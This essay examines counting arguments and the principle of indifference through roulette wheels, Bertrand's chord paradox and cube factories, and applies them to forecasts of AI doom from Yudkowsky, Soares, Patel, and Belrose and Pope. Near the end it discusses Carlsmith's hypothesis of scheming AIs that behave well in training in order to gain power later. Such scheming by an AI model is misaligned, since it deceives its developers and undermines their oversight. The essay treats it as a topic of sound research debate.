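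Patel replied that equal probability for every arrangement wasn't the most reasonable starting point. Yudkowsky then switched, in effect, from the space of arrangements to the space of goals an AI might pursue. He argued that almost any goal picked at random would be incompatible with human survival, and he imagined futures full of paperclips, staples or tiny spirals. This second argument assumes much more than the first, because it requires an AI that can rearrange the solar system, pursues its goal to the limit, and can't be stopped by anyone.

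The first argument fails as a forecast because it doesn't specify a time. A count of molecular arrangements gives the same answer for one second from now as for a million years from now. The answer is wrong for one second from now, since the molecules can't reach most of the other arrangements in that time. To turn the count into a probability, we would need to know how the solar system moves from one arrangement to another, and how fast.

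Patel also objected that people know what they train an AI to do and what data they use, so they aren't choosing a goal blindly. Yudkowsky replied that humans turned out very different from what evolution had optimised them for. Patel suggested that things stay roughly as they are unless there is a very good reason to expect otherwise. Yudkowsky answered that what Patel called normal was a brief flash in a universe 13.8 billion years old.

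Patel objected that a theologian could defend a prediction of the rapture in the same way, by pointing out how wild human history has already been. Yudkowsky replied that the rapture would violate the laws of physics. He then asked whether Patel expected intelligent beings to design other intelligent beings in the distant future, which would be an enormous break with everything before it. Patel did, and he admitted that this was a good point, but he thought it left open how and when such a change would come.

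Patel and Yudkowsky never agreed on what track record such a forecast needs. Patel compared Yudkowsky to an economist who predicts that a depression will destroy civilisation within ten years but can't name anything that will happen first. He would want to see some earlier predictions come true. Yudkowsky said that the end state is easier to predict than the path. He pointed out that being unable to predict the next lottery numbers doesn't give a ticket a 50 percent chance of winning, but Patel rejected the analogy.

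Near the end, Yudkowsky asked what someone who gives AI a fifty-fifty chance of going well is doing wrong. Patel answered that the person has no good theory of the space of outcomes. Yudkowsky objected that any account of that space is itself an elaborate theory, and that nobody had predicted the exact properties of GPT-4, the leading language model at the time. He asked whether Patel should then go back to fifty-fifty.

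If we need a theory of the space of possibilities to reject a probability of one half, we also need a theory to replace it with a number close to zero. Yudkowsky accepted that there is no simple recipe for finding the right thing to be ignorant about. He mocked an imaginary forecaster who counts one good outcome and two bad ones and concludes that the good outcome has a 33 percent chance.

### Hard calls and easy calls

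Yudkowsky and Soares opened their 2025 book with the same idea under the title "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", which they also use in the online supplement *Resources for Introduction*. Their hard calls include when a technology will arrive. According to the passages in *Book Review*, a long online review that largely agrees with them, they don't claim to know what the headlines about AI will be in two or ten years. They think it is an easy call to say what happens to everyone if somebody soon builds superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.

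Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their two main examples, the lottery ticket and an ice cube dropped into hot water. We can't calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but we know the ice will melt. In such cases, they write, "we know where almost all paths lead".

Quirk likes the distinction but objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to. Quirk also searched the book for everything it describes as an easy call, and the results include the predictions that a strong chess program will beat you and that Vesna Vulović would die in a 1972 plane crash. Vulović survived, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention the case to show that even easy calls can fail.

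Forecasts usually get worse further into the future, so the claim that an endpoint is easier to predict than the path needs an explanation. Commenters on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post about the plans of Yudkowsky's research institute, gave several examples of such endpoints. Chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction but can hardly observe the stages in between. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed after an hour. A person who can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish can still be certain that it will win.

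These endpoints are predictable for different reasons. We can calculate the atom's chance of surviving an hour, 1/2⁶⁰ or about one in 10¹⁸, from its decay rate and the fact that a decayed atom doesn't change back. Stockfish wins because it chooses moves that lead to winning positions, however rare those positions are. Only the chemical reaction is like the ice cube and the lottery, where the outcome depends on the number of arrangements of each kind.

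Human extinction, like the decay of the atom, can't be undone. If the risk were 1 percent every year, the chance of surviving 500 years would be under 1 percent. But a forecaster who uses this argument needs an estimate of the yearly risk and a reason to think it will persist, and can't get either by counting arrangements of molecules.

### Poincaré's wheel

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained why counting possibilities gives the right probabilities for some machines. In a passage that the philosopher John Norton translates in *Poincare arbitrary functions*, Poincaré imagines a wheel with a very large number of equal divisions, alternately red and black. Somebody spins it fast, and it stops with one division opposite a fixed mark. To calculate exactly how probable it is that this division is red, we would need to know how probable each starting speed is, and we have no idea.

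In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré lets this unknown distribution be any continuous function, meaning one with no sudden jumps. The probability of red is still about one half.

Imagine all the possible starting speeds in a row, each coloured according to where the wheel stops. A slightly faster spin takes the wheel to the next division, so the row consists of narrow red and black stripes. *Microequiprobability*, a blog post about the philosopher Michael Strevens's account of such devices, shows a probability curve over stripes like these. Each red stripe has a black neighbour of about the same width, and a smooth curve has almost the same height over both. When we add up all the pairs, red and black each get about half the total probability.

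The argument works whether the person spins gently or hard, because moving the curve along the row makes almost no difference. The mathematician Eberhard Hopf proved more general results of this kind in the 1930s. Philosophers call this approach the method of arbitrary functions.

The method also explains why the results of a long series of games agree with the calculated probabilities, which indifference can't explain. In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré distinguishes the advice he might give a gambler from what an observer would find by recording those games, and he thinks the agreement the observer finds needs an explanation. A gambler's lack of any reason to prefer red to black has no effect on where the wheel stops. The stripes make it stop on red half the time, provided that the speeds people actually use vary smoothly.

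### One pocket in thirty-six

Suppose a roulette wheel has 36 equal pockets. (Real wheels have one or two more.) Let t be the number of turns the ball makes relative to the wheel before it stops, including fractions of a turn. Only the fraction affects the result, since 20.3 turns and 21.3 turns end in the same pocket.

Our uncertainty about t has a density f(t), which is the probability per turn at each value of t. If the ball is equally likely to stop anywhere within a range of ten turns, the density is 0.1 throughout that range. Let M be the highest value of the density, and suppose that it has a single peak, so that it never rises again once it has started to fall. A pocket that covers a fraction w of the wheel then has a probability P such that

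w(1 − M) ≤ P ≤ w(1 + M)

To prove this, we can start with any one point on the rim. The ball stops there if it makes 20.3 turns, 21.3 turns, 22.3 turns and so on, so the density at that point is the sum of f at those values. While f is only rising or only falling, each value lies between the average of f over the turn before it and the average over the turn after it. The sum is therefore close to the area under the curve, which is 1. The difference comes from the turn that contains the peak and is at most M. Every point on the rim thus has a density between 1 − M and 1 + M, so the probability of a pocket of width w is w times a number in that range.

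With M = 0.1 and w = 1/36, the probability is between 2.5 and 3.1 percent. The pocket's target share, measured by length along the rim, is 2.8 percent. So someone who knows almost nothing about the spin can use the share as the probability and be nearly right.

The limits are even tighter for red. If red and black pockets alternate, the colours repeat every eighteenth of a turn. We can repeat the proof with an eighteenth of a turn as the unit, which divides the peak density by 18, so the probability of red is between ½(1 − M/18) and ½(1 + M/18).

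| Peak density M, per turn | Width of a flat distribution with that peak | Probability of one pocket | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 turns | 2.75% to 2.81% | 49.97% to 50.03% |
| 0.1 | 10 turns | 2.5% to 3.1% | 49.7% to 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 turn | 0% to 5.6% | 47.2% to 52.8% |
| 4 | a quarter of a turn | 0% to 13.9% | 38.9% to 61.1% |

These are limits for any density with a single peak of the given height, and most such densities come much closer to the share.

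People who describe their ignorance differently can also agree about the pocket. Suppose two people know only that the ball will make between 10 and 90 turns. One spreads credence evenly over the number of turns, and the other spreads it evenly over the starting speed. If friction slows the ball at a constant rate, the number of turns is proportional to the square of the speed. The first person then gives a 50 percent chance to more than 50 turns, and the second gives it 38 percent. But for any one pocket, the first person's answer is exactly 1/36, or about 2.78 percent, and the second's must be between 2.71 and 2.85 percent. The man in the lottery story and the lottery corporation did not reach this kind of agreement, because they disagreed about the outcomes themselves.

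### When we know too much about the spin

The result fails once somebody knows the spin to within a fraction of a turn. Suppose a player times the ball and works out that it will stop in a particular quarter of the wheel, with every point in that quarter equally likely. Each of the nine pockets there now has a probability of 11.1 percent and the other 27 have none, so no pocket's probability matches its 2.8 percent share of the wheel.

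The same player has learned much less about the colour. The nine pockets include either five reds or four, so the probability of red is 56 or 44 percent. To predict the colour reliably, the player would need to time the ball to within about one pocket. How well the target's share predicts its probability therefore depends on the target's arrangement as well as on the wheel. As the player's predictions improve, the share stops being a good guide sooner for a target that sits in one place than for one scattered in small pieces among the other outcomes.

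The method also requires the distribution of speeds to be smooth. A croupier with perfect control could use only the speeds that lead to red, and the density would then have a spike over every red stripe. Probability theory allows this, but we reject it because we know that human hands can't control a spin that finely. Strevens thinks the method gives such probabilities an objective basis, since they depend mostly on the physics of the wheel. A sceptic can still ask what justifies assuming smoothness, although this is a much weaker assumption than that every speed is equally probable.

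Even with thorough mixing, a target's probability can differ from its obvious share of the possibilities. Suppose one pocket on a 36-pocket wheel is sticky and also catches any ball that would otherwise have stopped in one of the next three. The pocket still covers 1/36 of the rim, but its probability is now about 4/36, or 11 percent, because four pockets' worth of spins end there. The probability depends on the fraction of starting conditions within each small range that lead to the target. On a fair wheel, that fraction equals the pocket's share of the rim.

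### Does the future mix its possibilities?

We should use a target's share as its probability only if two conditions hold. The process must turn small differences at the start into the full range of outcomes, in proportion to their shares, and we must know too little about the start to predict the outcome. A lottery machine meets both conditions. So does the glass of hot water after ten minutes, because the molecules have collided so many times that the ice cube's original shape no longer matters. The glass doesn't meet them after a hundredth of a second, when the ice cube is still there. The solar system doesn't meet them over the next week, since astronomers can predict Jupiter's position very closely.

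Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the process does mix when a civilisation builds superintelligence, at least for the AI's goals. *Book Review* quotes their claim that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict" and very unlikely to match ours, however people train it. The review adds that training, like evolution, can be chaotic and depend on the path it takes. If slight changes in training lead to very different goals, and few of those goals leave room for humans, then the AI will probably end up with goals that leave no room for humans, even if nobody can predict which ones.

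Patel would say that the target's share of the possibilities doesn't give its probability. In the interview, he said that a prior over every drive an AI could have might be the wrong way to think about the question, particularly for systems trained on human writing. He thinks we already know roughly which drives they will have. He also asked what someone would have predicted for spruce trees when humans first appeared. Most goals that an intelligent species might have don't involve spruce trees, yet the trees are still here. Yudkowsky replied that they would survive in the long run only if some people specifically wanted them to, and that Patel had chosen the example already knowing that the trees had survived.

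In the interview, Yudkowsky said that an alien who had watched 10,000 planets go through our situation could predict fairly well what a given kind of training produces. Humans haven't seen this happen, so he expects an AI to end up in "some random weird place" around what its training rewarded. This is less extreme than expecting a random draw from all possible goals, because the draw is from only one region of them. The relevant share is then the share of goals in that region that lead to good outcomes, which could be much larger or much smaller than the share among all possible goals.

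Suppose good futures occupy one of the 36 pockets on a wheel. If the process mixes completely, their probability is about 2.8 percent. If training always leads to one quarter of the wheel and spreads evenly within it, their probability is 11 percent when the pocket is in that quarter and zero when it isn't. Even if Patel is right that the process doesn't mix, good futures could be less likely than their share suggests. He would also need to show that they are near where training leads.

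Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is also incomplete, because a process can be unpredictable in detail without spreading its outcomes across all the possibilities. Nobody can forecast the weather in Madrid for a particular afternoon next July, and small disturbances today will change it. Snow is still extremely unlikely, whatever share of the possible kinds of weather it makes up, because the disturbances change the weather only within a limited range. An AI's exact preferences could be just as hard to predict even if all the preferences it might develop were compatible with human survival, or all were incompatible with it.

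For a roulette wheel, an experimenter can settle the question by repeating nearly the same spin and recording where the ball stops. Developers can similarly train AI systems that are too weak to be dangerous, starting from slightly different points each time, and check whether the systems' goals vary widely or cluster. They would still have to judge whether the pattern holds for much more capable systems. This method can't be used for a civilisation, because nobody can rerun its history.

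## What counts as one possibility?

A roulette pocket's share of the rim is a good guide to its probability because the spin spreads the ball evenly around the wheel. When people don't know the process that produces an outcome, they have to choose a quantity to spread their credence evenly over, and they often choose the first one that comes to mind. In 1888 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that this choice can change the answer to even a simple question about a circle.

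### Three answers for a random chord

An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the rim. A chord, a straight line between two points on the rim, is drawn at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Shackel (2007) goes through Bertrand's three answers in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*.

If the circle has a radius of 1, each side of the triangle is 1/2 from the centre. Chords get shorter further from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side if it is less than 1/2 from the centre.

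One method is to pick the chord's two ends. We can turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The three corners divide the rim into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner. If every point on the rim is equally likely, the probability is 1/3.

We could instead pick a direction for the chord and then its distance from the centre, treating all distances from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Half of them are below 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.

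Or we could pick the chord's midpoint, treating equal areas of the disc as equally likely. The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint lies within 1/2 of the centre. That inner disc has an area of π/4 and the whole disc has an area of π, so the probability is 1/4.

The last two methods disagree because the outer ring, from radius 1/2 to 1, covers as much of the radius as the inner disc but three times the area. Shackel would drop the midpoint method because all the diameters share one midpoint and so together get no weight, but that would still leave two answers, 1/3 and 1/2.

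Each answer is right for some physical procedure. According to *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026), throwing a stick across the circle gives 1/2, choosing the chord with two pebbles gives 1/3, and choosing its midpoint with one pebble gives 1/4. Shackel quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's objection to the view that Bertrand just forgot to say which procedure he meant: the principle of indifference was supposed to supply probabilities when nobody has told us which quantity is evenly distributed, so if somebody tells us, we no longer need it.

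### The cube factory

Van Fraassen has a simpler example of his own. In the version in Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference*, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 centimetres. What is the probability that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 centimetre?

Sides under 1 centimetre make up half the range from 0 to 2, so the answer by length is 1/2. The area of a face can be anything from 0 to 4 square centimetres, and a side of 1 centimetre gives an area of 1, so the answer by area is 1/4. The volume ranges from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, so the answer by volume is 1/8. In general, spreading credence evenly over the k-th power of the side gives (1/2)ᵏ, where k can be any positive number. For example, using the square root of the side gives about 0.71.

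Unlike the man in the lottery story, the people who give these answers haven't overlooked any cases. The side and the volume determine each other, so a person who knows nothing about one knows nothing about the other. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, also read Bertrand's problem as proof that relabelling the same events can change their probabilities.

### One to three years

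Forecasters face this choice whenever they ask how long something will take. Suppose someone predicts that a project will take between one and three years. A critic replies with an antiprediction, arguing that the prediction is probably wrong because this range is a small part of all the times the project could take. The table shows how small that part is on six scales. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in time gets equal weight. Speed here means the fraction of the project completed per year.

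| Scale | Range | Share for "one to three years" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each year | 0 to 100 years | 2% |
| Equal weight for each year | 0 to 1,000 years | 0.2% |
| Equal weight for each unit of speed | a day to a century | 0.2% |
| Logarithmic | a nanosecond to a century | 2.6% |
| Logarithmic | a day to a century | 10% |
| Logarithmic | a month to a decade | 23% |

The fourth figure uses a range from one nanosecond to a century. A century is about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ nanoseconds, so the range spans 18.5 powers of ten. Going from one year to three covers 0.48 of a power of ten, and 0.48/18.5 is 2.6 percent. If the range starts at one day instead, it spans only 4.56 powers of ten, so the same two years get four times the share.

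If the scale starts at a nanosecond, its halfway point is about 1.8 seconds, so anyone who adopts it should consider it an even bet that the project will be over by then. That might be reasonable for an unknown event in a particle detector, but not for a construction project. Starting at a day moves the halfway point to about 191 days.

The choice of endpoints can turn an antiprediction into a bold claim. Yudkowsky's prediction about self-improving AI ruled out everything between about six days and about 160 years, a range that takes up only about 7 percent of his scale. On a logarithmic scale from a day to a century, the part of that range below a century takes up about 83 percent, so expecting an outcome in that range becomes the cautious prediction.

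Removing the endpoints doesn't help. As the endpoints move outwards, the share of any fixed range falls towards zero, and without endpoints the equal weights no longer add up to 1. Statisticians call such a distribution improper. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that one can sometimes start from an improper distribution, as long as the data turn it into a proper one. A forecaster with no data about the project can't do that.

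### An answer that survives a change of description

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) thought that Bertrand's question has a single right answer. Bertrand doesn't specify the circle's size, position or orientation to the observer, so Jaynes thought the answer mustn't depend on them. He looked for the distribution that stays the same under scaling, translation and rotation.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, examines the derivation step by step. Because turning the circle makes no difference, the distribution can depend only on how far the chord's midpoint is from the centre. Changing the circle's size must also make no difference, so for a circle of radius 1, the probability of a midpoint within distance r of the centre is r^q for some positive q. The probability of a longer chord is therefore (1/2)^q, the same formula as for the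 cubes. The distance method fits this pattern with q = 1 and the midpoint method fits it with q = 2, but the endpoint method doesn't fit it. These two conditions allow any positive q, so the answer could still be anything between 0 and 1.

Jaynes determined q by requiring the distribution of chords to be the same wherever the circle is. He imagined throwing long straws at the floor. A straw that crosses one circle may also cross another nearby, and the two chords will have midpoints at different distances from their circles' centres. The distributions match only if q is 1, which makes the answer 1/2. Jaynes threw some straws at a circle and got results that agreed with this.

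Drory objects that Jaynes's argument assumes from the start that we choose chords by throwing straws. When the circle moves, a straw stays where it is. If we instead choose the chord's midpoint by dropping a pebble, the pebble stays where it is, but the line through it changes. Requiring that the circle's position make no difference then gives equal weight to equal areas, and the answer is 1/4. Drory derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same three symmetries by changing the method of selecting the chord. Shackel similarly objects that nothing in Bertrand's question connects a chord in one circle with a chord in another. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, find that Jaynes's other rule, maximum entropy, doesn't solve the chord problem either.

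Symmetry does help with units. The logarithm of a cube's volume is three times the logarithm of its side, so spreading probability evenly over one logarithmic scale also spreads it evenly over the other. If the sides range from 0.02 to 2 centimetres, a side under 1 centimetre has a probability of 85 percent whether we use length, area or volume. A logarithmic scale also gives a project the same probabilities whether we describe it by its duration or its speed, unlike the equal-weight scales in the table. But a logarithmic scale can't include 0, where the factory's range starts, and the choice of endpoints caused the spread from 2.6 to 23 percent.

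### Starting from whatever explains the rest

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), the American philosopher Michael Huemer instead proposes giving equal credence to the possibilities at the most basic level of explanation. Causes are more basic than their effects, for example, and parts are more basic than wholes.

In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and makes sure it is off otherwise. If we treat the lamp's two states as equally likely, the probability that it is on is 1/2. If we treat the three colors as equally likely, the probability is 1/3. Huemer prefers 1/3 because the marble's color explains whether the lamp is on, and not the other way round. The same reasoning shows why the man who gave his lottery ticket even odds was wrong, since the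 combination drawn explains whether he wins.

Huemer applies the rule to a brain that someone has put into one of 4 million physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 pleasant and the rest neutral. Treating pain, pleasure and neutral feeling as equally likely makes the probability of pain 1/3. Treating the physical states, which he considers more basic, as equally likely makes it 2.5 percent.

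We can also apply the rule to a puzzle about a car journey. Sue drove 100 miles in between one and two hours. What is the probability that she took less than an hour and a half? If we give each minute equal weight, the answer is 1/2. It becomes 2/3 if we give each unit of speed equal weight, because her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour and had to be above 66.7 to finish in under an hour and a half. Huemer chooses 2/3, since Sue's speed caused her arrival time. But the rule depends on our knowing why things happened. If Sue had an appointment and adjusted her speed to arrive on time, her planned duration would explain her speed, and the rule would give 1/2.

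Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, can't see how Huemer's rule would apply to the cube factory. That seems right as long as we know nothing about the factory. But length is basic if the workers cut blocks to a chosen length, and volume is basic if they pour measured amounts of metal into adjustable moulds. Huemer says his rule won't settle every case, and we sometimes don't know what the most basic level is. When we don't know, he would start from the deepest level we know about and revise our credences if we discover a deeper one.

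Huemer uses the rule mainly to defend learning from experience. Suppose an unknown process produces either A or B each time, and it has produced 98 As in a row. If we began by treating every possible sequence of As and Bs as equally likely, the probability of another A is still 50 percent, because the sequence that continues with A and the one that continues with B have equal weight. If we began by treating every value of the process's underlying chance of producing A as equally likely, the probability is 99 percent. Huemer defends the second starting point because the chance explains the sequence. In arguments about the future, a person who treats all complete histories of the world as equally likely is like the person who counts sequences, and can't use anything they observe to predict what will happen next.

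Smithson replies that the problem of choosing a partition recurs at the deeper level. We can divide the possible laws into "the chance of A is stable" and "it isn't", but we can also add a law under which the chance is stable until the last observation and zero afterwards. The 98 As fit both laws equally well. If the stable law, the law with the sudden drop and "anything else" start with equal credence, and each result is a coin toss under "anything else", the probability of another A falls to just under 50 percent. Most people would call the sudden drop artificial, but Huemer's rule alone doesn't exclude it, since both laws are at the same level.

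A similar dispute has arisen over AI. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) point out that Huemer's rule might support counting an AI's possible goals if the goals came first and caused its behaviour. They think "goals" are better understood as a way of describing patterns in behaviour, in which case the behaviour comes first and the rule wouldn't support counting goals. They don't accept Huemer's rule, but their point shows that applying it depends on a theory of how the system works.

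### Weighting by simplicity

The sudden drop in Smithson's example suggests another repair, which is to give simpler possibilities more credence. A common version describes each possibility in a fixed language of zeros and ones, and halves its weight for each extra digit in its shortest description. A 10-digit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-digit one gives about one in a million.

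This sensibly favours "the chance stays the same" over "the chance stays the same until tomorrow and then drops to zero". It also means that a target's share no longer determines its probability. A run of 100 heads is one of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ equally numerous sequences of coin tosses, but "all heads" is a short description. If it takes 20 digits, the run gets a weight of about one in a million, which is more than a septillion times its share. Somebody who weights by simplicity can't argue that an outcome is improbable just because few of the possibilities contain it. They would have to show that it takes a long description.

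The length of a description depends on the language. Any general-purpose language can translate another by adding a fixed set of instructions, which limits the difference in length. But if those instructions take 20 binary digits, the weights can differ by a factor of about a million, which is more than the gap between a probability of one in ten and one in a million. Belrose and Pope make the related objection that if "simple" means "short in a language that gives short descriptions to likely things", then simplicity is just another word for likelihood and can't be a reason for it.

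Giving simpler possibilities more weight doesn't suit every problem either. The combination 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 has a much shorter description than most lottery draws, but it is no more likely to win. We know this because we know how the lottery machine works.

### Is the principle itself at fault?

Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from the failure of these repairs. Shackel (2007) concluded that Bertrand's paradox refutes the principle of indifference as a general rule. In *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (2024), he describes it as a real paradox. He thinks the principle must be true, because it makes no sense for two events to have different probabilities when we have no reason to distinguish between them. Yet applying it to the chords implies that 1/3 equals 1/2. In his book *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference* (2024), he resolves the conflict by using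 a more general principle to limit where indifference applies.

Roger White, a philosopher at MIT, defends the principle by arguing that the mistake occurs before we assign any probabilities. In the cube example, suppose our evidence supports "the side is under 1" and "the side is over 1" equally well, and also supports each of the eight volume ranges, 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on up to 7 to 8, equally well. "The side is under 1" and "the volume is under 1" are the same claim, so our evidence must support "the volume is between 1 and 2" as well as it supports "the volume is between 1 and 8". That is absurd, because the second claim covers six more ranges that are each as well supported as the first. Our evidence therefore can't have been balanced in both ways. On this view, the contradiction comes from our misjudging when the evidence is balanced, not from the principle.

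White's defence saves the principle but makes it harder to use. A person looking at the cube factory feels equally ignorant about lengths and volumes, and White's argument shows that at least one of these feelings is mistaken, but not which one.

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, defends equal credences as a form of caution. If we add up a forecast's Brier scores over n cases, one of which is true, giving each case 1/n guarantees a total of 1 − 1/n. Any other forecast gives some case less than 1/n, and its total is worse if that case is true. Equal credences therefore have the best worst-case score. But the argument depends on the list of cases, just as maximum entropy does.

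Norton doubts that probabilities can come from ignorance. In *Problems for Probability*, he writes that dice give equal chances because we make them perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. He also complains, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, that a calculation can't supply the prior probabilities it starts with, and that "prudent or malicious choices" of them largely determine the result. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, similarly recommends that when a process determines the outcome, we base our credences on that process.

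Huemer responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that we can't do without prior probabilities. Evidence can only update an existing probability, so if nothing has a probability before the evidence arrives, nothing has one afterwards. I find it hard to see a way round this, but it only supports having some starting point, without supporting any particular one.

### "It's small however you count"

People who expect a target to be improbable can reasonably reply that it hardly matters that nobody knows the right space of possibilities, because the target is small in almost all of them. For example, they say that few of the possibilities would give us AI systems that want what is good for people, whether we count arrangements of molecules, goals or settings of a neural network. To find a space where that target is large, we would have to build a lot of specific information about human welfare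 into it.

We can make this reply precise. Divide the possible futures into a million cells, one of which is the target, and consider all the ways of distributing probability over them. If we don't favour any cell, the target gets one millionth on average. At most one distribution in a thousand can give it more than one thousandth, because otherwise its average would be above one millionth. So the target is improbable under almost every distribution.

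There are infinitely many ways to weight the distributions in such an average, and Shackel had objected that choosing between them would only repeat Bertrand's problem one level up. Sassoli de Bianchi answers part of this objection by proving that all weightings that treat cells of equal length alike lead to the same uniform average.

But he also proves that no probability measure can stay the same both when we rearrange the cells and when we stretch or shrink them, so the sizes of the cells have to come from somewhere else. A companion paper, *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026), concludes generally that indifference "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing". In the example above, the target's probability was small in almost every distribution because we made it one cell in a million. If we divide the same futures into "good" and "bad" and don't favour either, each has an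 average probability of one half.

Counting spaces can give opposite results for the cubes, depending on which spaces we count. If we spread credence evenly over the side, its square, its cube and so on in turn, a side under 1 centimetre has a probability below 1 percent from the seventh power onwards. A small cube is therefore very improbable in all but six of these infinitely many spaces. If we instead use powers of the amount by which the side falls short of 2 centimetres, a side under 1 centimetre has a probability above 99 percent from the seventh power onwards. Someone could fairly object that the shortfall is an odd thing to measure, but that objection relies on a judgement about which spaces are reasonable, and the claim about "almost every space" was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

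The same goes for the complaint that a space favourable to humans has information about humans built into it, because how much information a space contains depends on the language we use to describe it. Training an AI on human writing also builds information about humans into the AI, so whether the space should include that information depends on how the AI was trained.

### When several spaces agree

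Agreement can still be useful. If we are sure that somebody chose the chord with a stick, two pebbles or one pebble, then the probability of a longer chord is between 1/4 and 1/2, however we weigh the three procedures. Each space corresponds to a procedure that might really have been used, and together they cover every possibility. We can't treat length, area and volume the same way until we know, for each of them, some way the factory could work that would make it evenly distributed. Adding the fourth and fifth powers of the side to the list would make more of the answers low without telling us anything about the factory.

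Different spaces can all give an outcome a low probability, but those probabilities can still differ widely. The probability that a random chord passes within 1/100 of the radius from the circle's centre is about 0.64 percent if we choose the chord by its endpoints, 1 percent by its distance from the centre and 0.01 percent by its midpoint. The largest is a hundred times the smallest. A forecaster could reasonably say "unlikely" on this basis but would have no grounds for choosing between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand.

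Agreement between forecasters is most informative when the target is so narrow that no plausible process would favor it. Consider the prediction that the winner of a national election will get exactly 17,482,113 votes. Forecasters might spread their credence over the number of votes, the percentage or the turnout. If none of them would put more than one chance in a million on any single total, the probability is at most one in a million whichever quantity they choose. They can use different spaces of possibilities as long as they agree that nothing concentrates the outcomes on that one number. More generally, if the density of a forecast is never higher than M, a target of width w has a probability of at most M × w.

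"One to three years" isn't narrow in this sense, because many projects have a schedule that can put most of the probability inside that range. A particular lottery ticket winning is a narrow outcome unless somebody has rigged the machine. The limit on the probability of good futures is low only if no plausible process concentrates its outcomes on them, and many people are trying to build such a process.

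## How much does effort or selection toward the target change its probability?

A single ordinary piece of evidence can make an outcome probable even when its target share is very small. Suppose a newspaper prints the correct lottery result 99 percent of the time, and this morning it reports one of the 13,983,816 possible combinations as the winner. Before reading the newspaper, a reader should have given that combination a probability of about 0.00000007. Afterwards the probability should be 99 percent, provided that the newspaper is equally likely to print any of the wrong combinations when it makes a mistake.

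If this combination won, the paper had a 0.99 chance of printing it. If another one won, the paper could print this one only by making a mistake, which has a 0.01 chance, and then picking this particular one of the 13,983,815 wrong combinations. The report is therefore 99 × 13,983,815, or about 1.4 billion, times as likely if this combination won. Before the report, the odds that it had won were 1 to 13,983,815, and multiplying them by 99 × 13,983,815 gives 99 to 1. The number of combinations cancels out, so the answer would be the same for a lottery with a trillion of them.

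The assumption about mistakes matters a great deal. If half of the paper's mistakes happen because somebody leaves the placeholder 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 on the page, a reader who sees that combination in the paper should think it has only about a 1 in 71,000 chance of having won.

A ticket holder would also learn much less from a phone app that displays only "won" or "lost" than from the newspaper, even if the app were right about 99 percent of winning tickets and 99 percent of losing ones. Every time the app is wrong about a losing ticket, it displays "won". The odds that a ticket holder who sees "won" has actually won are therefore 99 to 13,983,815, or about one in 141,000.

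### Smallness in bits

We can express a target's smallness in bits, as log₂(1/target share). A target that covers half the possibilities has one bit, and each further halving adds another. The jackpot has 23.7 bits. Evidence that doubles the odds of the target supplies one bit in its favour, so reaching even odds takes about as many bits of evidence as the target has bits of smallness. The newspaper supplies 30.4 bits, which leaves 6.6 to spare and gives the jackpot odds of about 99 to 1 in favour, while the app supplies only 6.6 bits in total.

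Selection, meaning any process that favours some possibilities over others, such as design, evolution or training, can make an outcome more likely, much as evidence can make a belief more likely to be true. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives an example. He asks whether an advanced AI might behave well in training as a way of gaining power later, which he calls scheming. Using a ratio he says he made up, he supposes that for every goal that wouldn't lead to scheming there are 2¹⁰⁰ that would, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's internal settings. If each adjustment can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra adjustments are enough to overcome the ratio. Carlsmith had heard that training a very large model might take more than a million adjustments.

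Adjustments make a non-scheming goal more likely only if they remove a larger share of the scheming goals than of the others. An adjustment that removes half of each leaves the ratio unchanged. If each adjustment doubles the odds of a non-scheming goal, 100 of them produce even odds and 107 produce odds above 99 to 1. If each one raises the odds by only 1 percent, reaching even odds takes about 7,000 adjustments, which is still a small part of a million. But if training rewards both kinds of goal equally, even a million adjustments can leave the odds unchanged.

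Carlsmith compares his example to AI researcher Mark Xu's observation that strong evidence is common. When a stranger gives their name, people believe it at once, although few would have guessed it beforehand. If a target occupies one millionth of the possible futures, a forecaster who starts from that probability shouldn't be surprised if a quick look at the process that produces the outcome changes the estimate a lot.

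### Wings and chess moves

Factories build cars every day, even though most arrangements of car parts aren't a car. Carlsmith uses this comparison, which he first heard from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, to show how counting possibilities can go wrong when somebody is choosing among them. Someone in 1900 could have made the same argument against powered flight, since hardly any arrangement of wood, cloth and metal will carry a person through the air under its own power. The Wright brothers flew one that did in December 1903.

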